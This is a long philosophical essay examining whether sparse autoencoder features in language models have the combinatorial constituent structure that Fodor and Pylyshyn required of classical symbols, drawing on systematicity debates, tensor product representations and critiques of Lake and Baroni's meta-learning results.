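# Do sparse dictionary features have the combinatorial syntax of classical symbols?

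## Sparse features and the dispute over symbols

Sparse dictionary features are directions in the internal state of a neural network. A learning algorithm finds them by approximating each state as a sum of a few items from a long list, the dictionary. In a language model, many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, one is active on forms of the verb "grow" and another on legal citations. Researchers use them to describe what a model represents as it processes text.

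Symbols, in the sense cognitive science took from logic, have meanings and combine into expressions. The meaning of an expression depends on its parts and how they fit together. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words but differ in meaning. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the neural networks of their day had meaningful states but no such expressions. Language models are also neural networks, and their states are often described using sparse features, so the objection can now be applied to those features specifically.

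### From words to activation vectors

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "John loves Mary." might become four tokens, the three words and the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector at one token position, as it develops from layer to layer, the "residual stream". Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. In large models the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

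Within a layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, forms a weighted sum of information from their streams, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head attends to and what information it copies are separable, because different matrices determine them.

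The stream at "Mary" can therefore come to hold information about "John" and "loves", but the stream at "John" can hold nothing about "Mary", since attention in these models only carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The full stop is a better place to study the whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, analyse the vector at that position in several language models, relying on earlier findings that it captures the content of the preceding sentence.

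### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. If there is a direction from male to female, a step along it should lead from the vector for "king" to somewhere near the vector for "queen", and the same step should lead from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a strong version, on which every feature that a network uses has a linear direction, and a weak version, on which some do. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B are counterexamples to the strong version, because they represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is definite only once someone specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and what counts as the feature. One of their cases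 is a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers could tell black stones from white in its activations only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but they could tell "my stone" from "your stone" 99 per cent of the time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family". The version that matters most here, which Zhang and McCoy state, covers both single concepts and how they combine. On this version, each concept has a vector cᵢ, and the state of the network is the sum c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

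A network seems to need far more features than it has dimensions. Superposition is the proposed solution, in which features have directions that are nearly at right angles, because a high-dimensional space has room for many more of those than it has dimensions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) writes a state as x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the unit vector for a feature and aᵢ is its strength. The inner product of x with one direction, vⱼ, is aⱼ plus interference, which is the sum of aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ over the other active features. Interference tends to stay small while few features are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the three inner products are 1, −½ and −½, and discarding the negative values leaves the right answer. If the first two are active at strength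 1, the products are ½, ½ and −1, which still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every product is 0.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition would explain polysemanticity, a common problem in which a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Both that paper and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) addressed the problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activation vectors as sums of a few directions.

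The autoencoder starts from one activation vector x, taken at one token position in one layer. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

Here b is an offset that is the same for all inputs, wᵢ is a vector and cᵢ a number that the encoder has learned for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most strengths come out as zero. The full list of strengths is the sparse code, and the features with non-zero strength, together with those strengths, make up the active set. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the code:

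x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one. During training the autoencoder adjusts all these quantities to make the following sum small, with x̂ standing for the rebuilt vector:

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, and if it were left out, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating it into distinct features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a low weight α on the second term gives accurate reconstructions, but with so many active features that the codes are hard to interpret, while a high α gives codes with few active features that lose information. Which features count as active at a position therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of α.

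Bricken and colleagues studied the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, rather than its residual stream, though the same equation applies to both. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096. They deliberately used a weak encoder, because recovering a sparse code exactly is an NP-hard problem that the transformer certainly does not solve, and a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot use. They still took no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

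In that founding work, Huben's group reported interpretable features in Pythia-70M, a small open model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scaled the method up to dictionaries of as many as 34 million features. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it pushed the model's output towards the bridge. By 2026 the sparse autoencoder has become a standard tool, but its reliability is disputed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the method beats random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests used to evaluate it. Work on the method continues, with *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) on the downstream effects of features and, in October, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) on their recovery. This dispute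 matters to the search for syntax because the active set may lack structure that exists in the model, and any tidy structure it does show may come partly from the autoencoder.

### One active set and its labels

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives a real active set from the 4,096-feature dictionary, for the token "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick* where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". Four features make contributions that are nonzero when rounded to two decimal places.

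| Feature | Strength, as a share of the feature's maximum | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45.44% | "grow" / "grown" |
| 3962 | 15.02% | words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (marked as doubtful) |
| 3139 | 12.43% | word endings with "-ing" |
| 3663 | 8.29% | physical or human-body-related verbs |

Grindrod admits to choosing this case because it is clean. In most positions, more features are active, and some of them are hard to interpret as part of the word's meaning.

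The labels come from outside the network. A person, or more often another language model, collects the texts on which a feature is most active and looks for what they have in common. Shu and colleagues also describe an output-based procedure, which compares the feature's direction with the vectors of the words the model can produce and lists the best matches. For one feature in their survey, that list includes "food", "foods" and "consumer", and a text that activates the feature is about starch and cooking pits. Either procedure can mislabel a feature. The automatic label for feature 3663 mentions physical actions involving force or effort, which fits growing grim poorly. Grindrod looked at the strongest examples and found that they were verbs that take a body part, as in "his knees flexed".

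Even if features 347 and 3139 represent the stem and the ending of "growing", the set of active features does not record that the ending belongs to the stem. This omission matters little here because the position holds only one word, so the ending could not belong to anything else. For a sentence with two nouns and a verb, the representation would also need to distinguish which noun plays which role.

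### What Fodor and Pylyshyn disputed

Connectionism modelled the mind with networks of simple units that send activity to one another along weighted connections. The classical approach modelled thought as operations on structured expressions, much as a Turing machine operates on the symbols on its tape. Fodor and Pylyshyn first argued that both camps agreed that internal states represent things. Connectionists assigned meanings to nodes (units or groups of units), and classicists assigned them to expressions. The two camps disagreed about how these meaningful items are related. The only basic relation between nodes in a connectionist network is causal, meaning that activity in one raises or lowers activity in another. Classical theory adds structural relations, above all the relation between a constituent and the whole that contains it.

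They illustrate this with two machines that infer A from A&B. The connectionist machine has a node labeled "A&B" connected to a node labeled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape has the expression "A" as a literal part, whereas nothing in the network's first node means A. The node's label contains an "A", but the label is there for the reader. Changing the labels would not affect how the network runs, but changing the symbols on the tape would affect how the classical machine runs.

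Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can have structured expressions, since it can implement a Turing machine. But they argued that a theory that includes a combinatorial system of representations is a theory of how a classical mind is built, not a connectionist theory of the mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's warning about labels applies directly to sparse features. Feature 3663 is a single direction, and the fact that its label, "Physical or human-body-related verbs", is a phrase with parts is no evidence that the direction has parts too. A direction usually involves many neurons, which gives it physical parts, but for Fodor and Pylyshyn it has constituents only if those parts are also meaningful.

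Fodor and Pylyshyn's discussion of "microfeatures" applies even more closely to a set of active features. Connectionists often represented a concept such as CUP by a collection of smaller features, such as has-a-handle, which could be mistaken for constituent structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that having a handle is at most part of the definition of a cup, just as "is an unmarried man" defines "is a bachelor" without being part of that phrase. The word "Mary", by contrast, is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

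The reconstruction equation gives some support to the view that the features in an active set are real parts of the vector, since each fᵢdᵢ is a term in a sum that approximates it, which is more than a causal link between two nodes. Grindrod has a good reason for caution. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts every sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be duplicates, and many words can be rebuilt by recombining them, yet no column is part of any word's meaning. Similarly, features are not parts of what a vector means just because they can rebuild it. Grindrod grants that people's ability to interpret the features is better evidence, but it is evidence only about individual features.

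Suppose, generously, that the active set at the full stop of "John loves Mary." contains a feature for John, a feature for loving and a feature for Mary, all accurately labelled. Wattenberg and Viégas call such a description a "bag of features" and connect their doubts about it to the 1988 dispute. A sum is the same in any order, so if "Mary loves John." activated the same three features at the same strengths, the two descriptions would be identical. A model that correctly answers who loves whom must represent the difference somewhere, perhaps in further features, at other token positions, or in the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The question is whether the dictionary also provides a way to combine features, so that the same three can make up two different thoughts.

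## The conditions a system of symbols must meet

A way of combining features counts as a syntax in the classical sense only if it meets a definition that Fodor and Pylyshyn give early in their paper. The definition has two parts, which cover representations and the processes that work on them.

The half about representations has three clauses. First, some representations are structurally atomic, meaning they have no meaningful parts, and others are molecular. Second, a molecular representation has syntactic constituents, which are themselves either atomic or molecular. Third, the content of a molecular representation is a function of the contents of its parts and its constituent structure. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", "Bill" is atomic, "John loves Mary" is a constituent with constituents of its own, and swapping "John" and "Mary" changes the thought attributed to Bill even though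 the words stay the same.

The condition on processes requires that operations apply to representations by virtue of their form. For example, one operation turns anything of the form P&Q into P. Given "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)", where ∨ means "or", it returns "(A∨B∨C)". The operation works the same way whatever expression takes the place of P, so it applies to new expressions and to expressions of any complexity.

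A classical machine may carry out many operations at once, may lack a central executive, and need not store its rules as explicit statements. So a transformer does not fail the standard merely because it works in parallel or because nobody can find an explicit rule in its weights.

### Structure in a physical state

Fodor and Pylyshyn mean the definition literally. Symbols correspond to physical states of the system, and the relation "part of" corresponds to some physical relation among those states. (How literally a part must be present in the whole is a dispute of its own.) In a footnote they describe a "physical instantiation mapping" from expressions to physical states, here called F. It begins with a physical state for each atomic symbol, F[A], F[B] and F[C]. It then needs a rule for building the state of a complex expression out of the states of its parts. For conjunction, with J standing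 for some physical relation between two states, the rule is:

F[P&Q] = J(F[P], F[Q])

Take "(A&B)&C". The outer "&" joins A&B to C, so P is "A&B" and Q is "C", and the rule gives J(F[A&B], F[C]). The first of those states belongs to an expression that is itself a conjunction, so the rule applies again:

F[(A&B)&C] = J( J(F[A], F[B]), F[C] )

The definition depends on the relation J appearing twice. Suppose the system stored the inner pair by some other relation, K. A process that finds two states related by J and returns the first would get from the whole expression to A&B but no further, because the state for A&B would contain no J. Getting from A&B to A would take a second process, sensitive to K, and deeper expressions would need a third and a fourth. With one recurring relation, a single process works at every depth. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow the relation to be either identical at each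 level or "functionally equivalent", so J and K could differ physically as long as the system's processes treated them alike.

The mapping also shows why encoding each symbol is not enough. "(A or B) and C" and "A or (B and C)" contain the same symbols, but if A is true and C is false, the first is false and the second is true. A state that recorded only which symbols were present would be the same for both. Plain vector addition could not serve as J, because F[A] + F[B] + F[C] is the same vector however the terms are grouped.

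The physical properties that encode the structure must also be the ones that make the system behave as it does. A machine with structured expressions would not be classical if its operation did not depend on that structure. This causal condition matters for anyone who reads structure out of a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that a probe can recover a property that has no bearing on how well the network does its task. A researcher who finds a parse tree in the activations must therefore also show that the network's output depends on it.

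### Labels and definitions

The grammar of a label has no effect on how a network runs, as the two machines that infer A from A&B showed, so it is not constituent structure, even though it looks like it. A classical machine, by contrast, is sensitive to the form of its expressions, and even replacing one with a synonym can change the computation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that labels can influence how a network is built, though not how it operates. An engineer may use labels as a plan for the wiring, as in Dana Ballard's theorem-proving network, where a mechanical procedure turned a set of labels into connections. The labels of sparse features don't have even this influence, because people or other models write them after training ends.

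Definition is the other relation that can be mistaken for constituency, as with has-a-handle and CUP. When sets of microfeatures overlap, the overlap reflects a relation between the things to which the predicates apply (cups are a subset of the things with handles), not a part-whole relation like that of "Mary" to "John loves Mary". A language could have "cup" and "has-a-handle" as two unstructured words, and it would still be true by definition that cups have handles.

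Whether a system has real constituents is therefore independent of how finely it divides up its concepts. If CUP is primitive, one can ask whether it combines with other representations into structured wholes, and if has-a-handle is primitive instead, one can ask the same about has-a-handle. A larger dictionary that splits one broad feature into ten narrow ones changes the primitives but does not settle whether they combine. Writing a role into a primitive, as with a feature for "John-subject", does not give the system real constituents either, unless that feature has parts of its own.

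### Systematicity and productivity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main reason for holding representations to such a demanding standard is systematicity. Native English speakers who can understand "John loves the girl" can always understand "the girl loves John" too. If they had learned English from a phrase book, this would be a coincidence, since one can memorise any page of a phrase book without the others. A phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

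Constituent structure explains why. Suppose that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves John", "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the grammar understands all four. If sentences were atomic, understanding one would no more imply understanding another than knowing "rabbit" implies knowing "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same argument to thought. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, they argue, so the two mental representations must have the same parts. They are confident that the same holds for animals, though they call this an empirical question. They would find it very odd if a creature could learn to pick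 the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

For the explanation to work, the shared parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from one whole to the next. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", because neither word has its usual meaning there. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, held that such shifts are normal in a network, and that "coffee" in one context has only a family resemblance to "coffee" in another. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something slightly different in each premise, it is hard to see why the conclusion should follow. However, they require only that a part make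 "approximately the same" contribution each time, and they do not say how much its meaning can vary.

An obvious connectionist answer is to build networks that have a node for aRb only if they also have a node for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible, but object that it stipulates systematicity without providing a mechanism that produces it. Symbolic systems are not guaranteed to be systematic either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, note that one can contrive a symbolic system with gaps, for example by adding a clause that lets the term a appear only in the first place of a relation. Such a system is more complicated than the one without the clause, so they conclude that symbolic systems are systematic "by default". This makes constituent structure the best explanation of systematicity, though not the only conceivable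 one.

The older argument, from productivity, is that a person can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences with finite means, by building the meanings of complex expressions recursively from the meanings of their parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted the premise, because people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this sentence overloads memory, and that other recursive sentences, such as those in the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built", are easy. A Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn leave the productivity argument undecided and rest their case on systematicity, which doesn't require idealising to unlimited capacity. Systematicity is also the more useful argument for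 activation vectors, since a vector of fixed width and finite numerical precision has only finitely many states.

### Why good behaviour is not enough

Even if systematicity is the evidence for structure, testing whether a network behaves systematically is not enough to show that it has structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. One speaker might have two terms, a relation and a rule for combining them. Another might have a list of four unanalysed items, which is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language. Both speakers produce and understand the same four sentences, so no test of their behaviour within the language will tell them apart. But the list, unlike the terms and rule, does not explain why a speaker has all four sentences rather than three. If the second speaker lost one item, the other three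 would be unaffected, whereas if the first lost the term b, three sentences would go at once.

The most prominent claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn rests on behaviour. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave 25 people 14 examples in an invented language and asked them to interpret 10 new instructions. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. The people gave exactly the right sequence 80.7 per cent of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained an ordinary transformer, with no symbolic machinery added, on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. At test time the network's weights were frozen, and it had to interpret each new instruction using the study examples in its input. The best network was right on every instruction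 when the experimenters took its most probable answer, and 82.4 per cent of the time when they sampled from its range of answers. It also made some of the same errors as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. On two established benchmarks, the method brought error rates below 1 per cent in tests of new words and word combinations rather than new sentence structures.

This was an advance, because earlier networks had done badly on tests of this kind, and here a standard architecture learned to use new words from a handful of examples. The perfect score is better evidence of systematic behaviour than the closeness of 82.4 to 80.7, because the training data included human-like errors at about the rate people make them.

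Goodale and Mascarenhas tested how far that behaviour extends, using the "algebraic" version of the network, which had learned only from correct answers and had generalised best. They kept Lake and Baroni's study examples, generated 100 new random instructions in the same language, and ran each one under every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the instructions right under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

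One of the failures involved the phrase "red surround blue after blue thrice". Suppose that "surround" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" swaps what stands on either side of it. The phrase then means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Blue is the held-out colour, so the study examples show its word only by itself and never with an operation. The network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but with red in first place it gave the intended answer in 46 per cent of the assignments, or 64 per cent when the study examples were shuffled. (Goodale and Mascarenhas report upper limits of 70 and 86 per cent, which also count a second way of grouping the words that the grammar did not intend.) Success also depended on which colour was held out, although the grammar treats all colours alike. With the examples in fixed order,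 the success rate was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow.

The network had trained on operations that produced two to eight circles. It could not learn to repeat something once or nine times, and when the study examples included such a rule, it could not copy an answer that the examples already contained. Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained a network without fourfold repetition, and it did not generalise reliably to four.

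In an independent check, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation tasks used combinations of rules that had already occurred in the 100,000 training tasks, if we ignore which word names which colour or rule. High scores on those tasks could therefore be partly due to memory for rule patterns. When Woydt and colleagues reran another version of the network ten times on each instruction, it succeeded 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time on its three worst tasks. On the worst task, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

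These results are strong evidence against the claim that the network is systematic. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that it is human-like, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new instructions, though they strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same pattern. The results also do not carry over to large language models, which differ from this network in scale and training.

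Like success, failure on a behavioral test is inconclusive evidence about a network's internal representations. Vegner and colleagues observe that a network may have systematic representations and still behave unsystematically because a later component uses them poorly. They also discuss COGS, a benchmark used by Lake and Baroni in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. When a revised version changed the form of the required answers but not their meaning, the same models did much better on new sentence structures, so the original scores evidently depended partly on the answer format.

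In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) turn the point about behaviour against the classicists. They argue that neural networks now meet the behavioural standards by which people were once judged to use symbols. If they are right, meeting those standards cannot show that people use symbols. They admit that networks are still less compositional than people, and that small changes of wording can alter a language model's behaviour unexpectedly. They also stress that the successful networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems, such as natural language and computer code. But they think the case for symbols in human thought now needs new evidence, including evidence about how networks represent symbolic structure internally. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree with them about what Lake and Baroni achieved, but on either view a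 test score does not show what form the representation takes.

### A checklist for feature descriptions

The definition and the arguments behind it give six conditions that a dictionary of sparse features must meet. The first and last closely follow Fodor and Pylyshyn's wording, and the other four spell out what "constituent structure" has to include.

1. Atoms are distinct from compounds. Some representations have no meaningful parts, and others consist of meaningful parts. A dictionary that gave every complex content its own indivisible feature would fail.
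2. The same item is reusable in different roles. Whatever represents Mary when John loves her also represents Mary when she loves John, and makes approximately the same contribution to both thoughts.
3. There is binding. The state records which item fills which role in which proposition, even when it carries two propositions at once.
4. There is nesting. A compound can fill a role inside a larger compound, and the same relation, or a functionally equivalent one, joins the parts at every level.
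5. Order is recorded wherever it matters to the content, as in "knock, then enter". Any physical relation that preserves the order will do, and it need not be position in a row.
6. The parts and their arrangement together determine the meaning, and the physical properties that encode the arrangement cause the behaviour. If an experimenter changes the arrangement and leaves the parts alone, the network should go on to act as though it represented the other thought.

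## How literally a constituent must be present

All six conditions depend on what it takes for one representation to be part of another. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "Mary", but a vector can encode that sentence even if no part of the vector stands for Mary. A suitable calculation may still recover "Mary" from the whole vector. Philosophers have disagreed since 1990 about whether such a vector has constituents, and whether sparse features meet the six conditions can depend on the answer.

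### The argument from tokens

The dispute began when Smolensky tried to meet the 1988 challenge with tensor product representations. In these, a network multiplies the vector for each item by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and adds the products, so that "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get different vectors. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. They argued that Smolensky's networks can explain systematicity only if their processes are causally sensitive to constituent structure, and that networks with such processes are at best a way of building a classical machine.

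Their argument that the processes cannot be sensitive to structure depends on tokens. A token of an expression is a single physical instance of it, such as one patch of ink or one stretch of speech. Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes a stipulation that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Written sentences meet this condition. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (1996) defends Smolensky but agrees that tensor products do not. The pattern of activity that represents Jack loving Jill in a network need not contain the pattern that represents Jack by himself. If it does, that is an accident, whereas a classical system cannot represent Jack loving Jill without tokening its symbol for Jack.

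The rest of Fodor and McLaughlin's argument is that constituents must be able to cause things. To infer P from P&Q, a mind needs a process that responds to P as a part of P&Q. Physical processes respond only to what is physically present, which in Smolensky's network is the activity of the units. The vectors for Jack, loving and Jill can be obtained by decomposing this activity mathematically, but until something does decompose it, Fodor and McLaughlin consider them "imaginary" and so unable to cause anything. Smolensky could add machinery that extracts the vectors and operates on them separately, but the network would then implement a classical architecture.

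Fodor and McLaughlin also accuse Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that represents structure. For example, the phrase "the first sentence of *Moby-Dick*" refers to the sentence "Call me Ishmael" but contains none of its words. Aydede finds Fodor and McLaughlin ambivalent on this point, since elsewhere they seem willing to grant that tensor products have constituent structure "in an extended sense".

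They also renewed the 1988 objection that connectionists can only stipulate systematicity, which they called a law of nature. They argued that classical architecture guarantees the law because a thinker who produces aRb has tokens of a, R and b, whereas Smolensky could wire a network to pair aRb with *The Last of the Mohicans* as easily as with bRa. This argument is weaker than the one about causes. Hadley (1996) points out in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* that having tokens of a, R and b does not let anyone think bRa unless some algorithm can combine them that way. A classicist who assumes a suitable algorithm must let the connectionist assume suitable connection weights. Guarini adds that if a network builds its vectors by tensor products, the same multiplication and addition that produce a vector for aRb will also produce one for bRa.

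### Parts that explain without causing

Smolensky maintained that his vectors do have constituents, and that his critics underestimated distributed representations, which are patterns of activity over many units. A network can retrieve the constituents on demand. Guarini describes one that holds the vector for "Jack loves Jill", receives the vector for Jack as a query, and returns the vector for the subject role.

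Retrieval does not answer the argument about causes, because the parts become explicit only once the network retrieves them. Smolensky's later position was that they need not cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, summarises it as the claim that vectors encode classical trees, whose structure "acausally" explains how concepts compose. He replies that this sounds like an offer of something for nothing, and that it fails on examination. His reply fits the earlier argument, because if the tree causes nothing, it is hard to see how it could be the reason a mind that thinks P&Q goes on to think P.

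Hadley suggests that the parts can still have causal influence. When a network builds a complex vector out of simpler ones, the simpler ones determine the complex vector's mathematical properties, which affect what the network does next. The vector for John therefore influences later processing through the whole it helped to produce, even if the whole contains no token of it. This answers the objection that the parts cause nothing, but it gives up the stipulation that they must be present whenever the whole is.

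Smolensky also denied that his networks merely implement classical machines. Guarini explains that one level of description implements a higher one only if the higher level gives a complete and precise account of how the system changes over time. A Pascal program does this because it fully determines what the machine code will do. In Smolensky's networks, the description of individual units is complete, but the description in terms of representations is only approximate. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that a science can often gain precision by going down a level without discrediting the level above. A sparse dictionary also describes a model's activations only approximately, because it leaves a reconstruction error. If the model's later layers use what is in that error, no account in terms of features alone will be complete. That would count against calling the model a classical machine, but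 Fodor and Pylyshyn's three clauses about representations do not require completeness.

### Concatenative and functional composition

The philosopher Tim van Gelder, also writing in 1990, gave the two sides a common vocabulary. Composition is concatenative when a token of the whole contains tokens of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. It is functional when the parts can be reliably computed from the whole but are not present in it.

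Arithmetic offers a simple example of functional composition. Let John be 1, loves be 2 and Mary be 3. A sentence is encoded by raising 2 to the number of the subject, 3 to the number of the verb and 5 to the number of the object, then multiplying the results. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Factorising either number recovers every word and its role, yet the numerals do not contain the words in any systematic way. For example, both sentences include "loves", which is 2, but the digit 2 appears only in 2250.

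Van Gelder held that classical theorists are deeply committed to concatenation. He concluded that connectionists could use compositional representations and still reject the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like mental symbols. This requires a network that can use functional structure as well as store it. Fodor and McLaughlin's point about extraction would still apply to someone who had to factorise 2250 before answering questions about it.

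### A transformation without unpacking

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) tested whether a network can use such structure directly. He used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object each had five possible fillers, which gave 125 sentences of each type.

A recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network devised by Jordan Pollack, first compressed the sentences. Each word started as a pattern over 13 units. The network took in three items at a time, using 39 units, passed them through a layer of 13 units, and learned to reproduce the original 39 values as output. The middle layer's 13 values then served as a code for all three items. Because this code is the same size as the code for one word, the network could take it in as an item in a larger structure, which is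 how it encoded the phrases inside the passive sentences. It learned to encode all 250 sentences well enough to decode them.

Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the remaining 50. The output decoded to the correct passive sentence in all 50 cases, so the network had not simply memorised its training pairs. The success rate on new sentences was also 100 per cent when going from passive to active.

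A classical machine would have to pick out "John" and "Michael" before it could move them, and Chalmers concludes that his network never does so. The design partly supports him, because the second network's 13 hidden units cannot hold three words side by side in their original 39-unit form. They could still hold more compact traces of the words, which a classicist might count as extraction.

The test was also narrow. The encoder had already learned all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the network that transformed them. Training used 75 of the 125 combinations, so every name had almost certainly appeared in it as both subject and object, and the test included no new sentence structures. Chalmers himself says that people don't need to see more than half of the possible sentences to learn such a transformation, and that what matters is that the finished network exists. According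 to Hadley, McLaughlin later denied that the network was a counterexample to the classical position. But the claim under test was that structure without tokens cannot guide processing, and even a small success is strong evidence against a claim of impossibility.

### What "classical" commits one to

Aydede argued in 1997 that a network whose structure is only implicit in its vectors would still have a language of thought, though of a new kind, if it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition. That definition does not mention concatenation, which Aydede treats as a matter of implementation, and the original arguments for a language of thought, such as the one from systematicity, support only what the definition includes. Van Gelder and Guarini would instead count it as evidence against the language of thought if networks like this one used implicit structure.

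Aydede does not claim that any network has met it. He notes that Fodor and McLaughlin seem to think structure-sensitive processing without tokens would violate the laws of nature rather than logic, and that they offer little argument for this. He judges the empirical question "not proven".

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, reaches a similar conclusion while keeping the strict notion of a part. He takes complex symbols to have other symbols as literal parts, which may be spread out in space, like written words, or in time, like spoken ones. But he holds that, on careful analysis, the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky and van Gelder use syntactically structured representations. He also distinguishes implementing a language of thought from implementing a design that classicists already had in mind, so a network could do the first without doing the second.

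Much of the disagreement is therefore over the word "classical". Fodor and McLaughlin reserve it for systems that token their constituents, as does Guarini, but Aydede does not. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, counts a language of thought as classical only if its representations and computations are digital. By that criterion, sparse features might be nonclassical however they combine, because their strengths are graded. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition does not include this requirement, and Piccinini complains that recent work is often unclear about what the classical hypothesis requires.

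Whether networks have and use functional structure is still an open question, whichever word one prefers. McCoy (2025), for example, presents the hypothesis that trained networks implicitly use tensor product representations without being designed to, and tests it by fitting tensor products to the networks' vectors.

### Applying both readings to features

At first sight, dictionary features fit the strict reading well, because an active feature for Mary is a term in the sum that reconstructs the activation vector. This seems closer to literal presence than anything in Smolensky's scheme, where the vector for Mary enters the sum only after being multiplied by a role vector.

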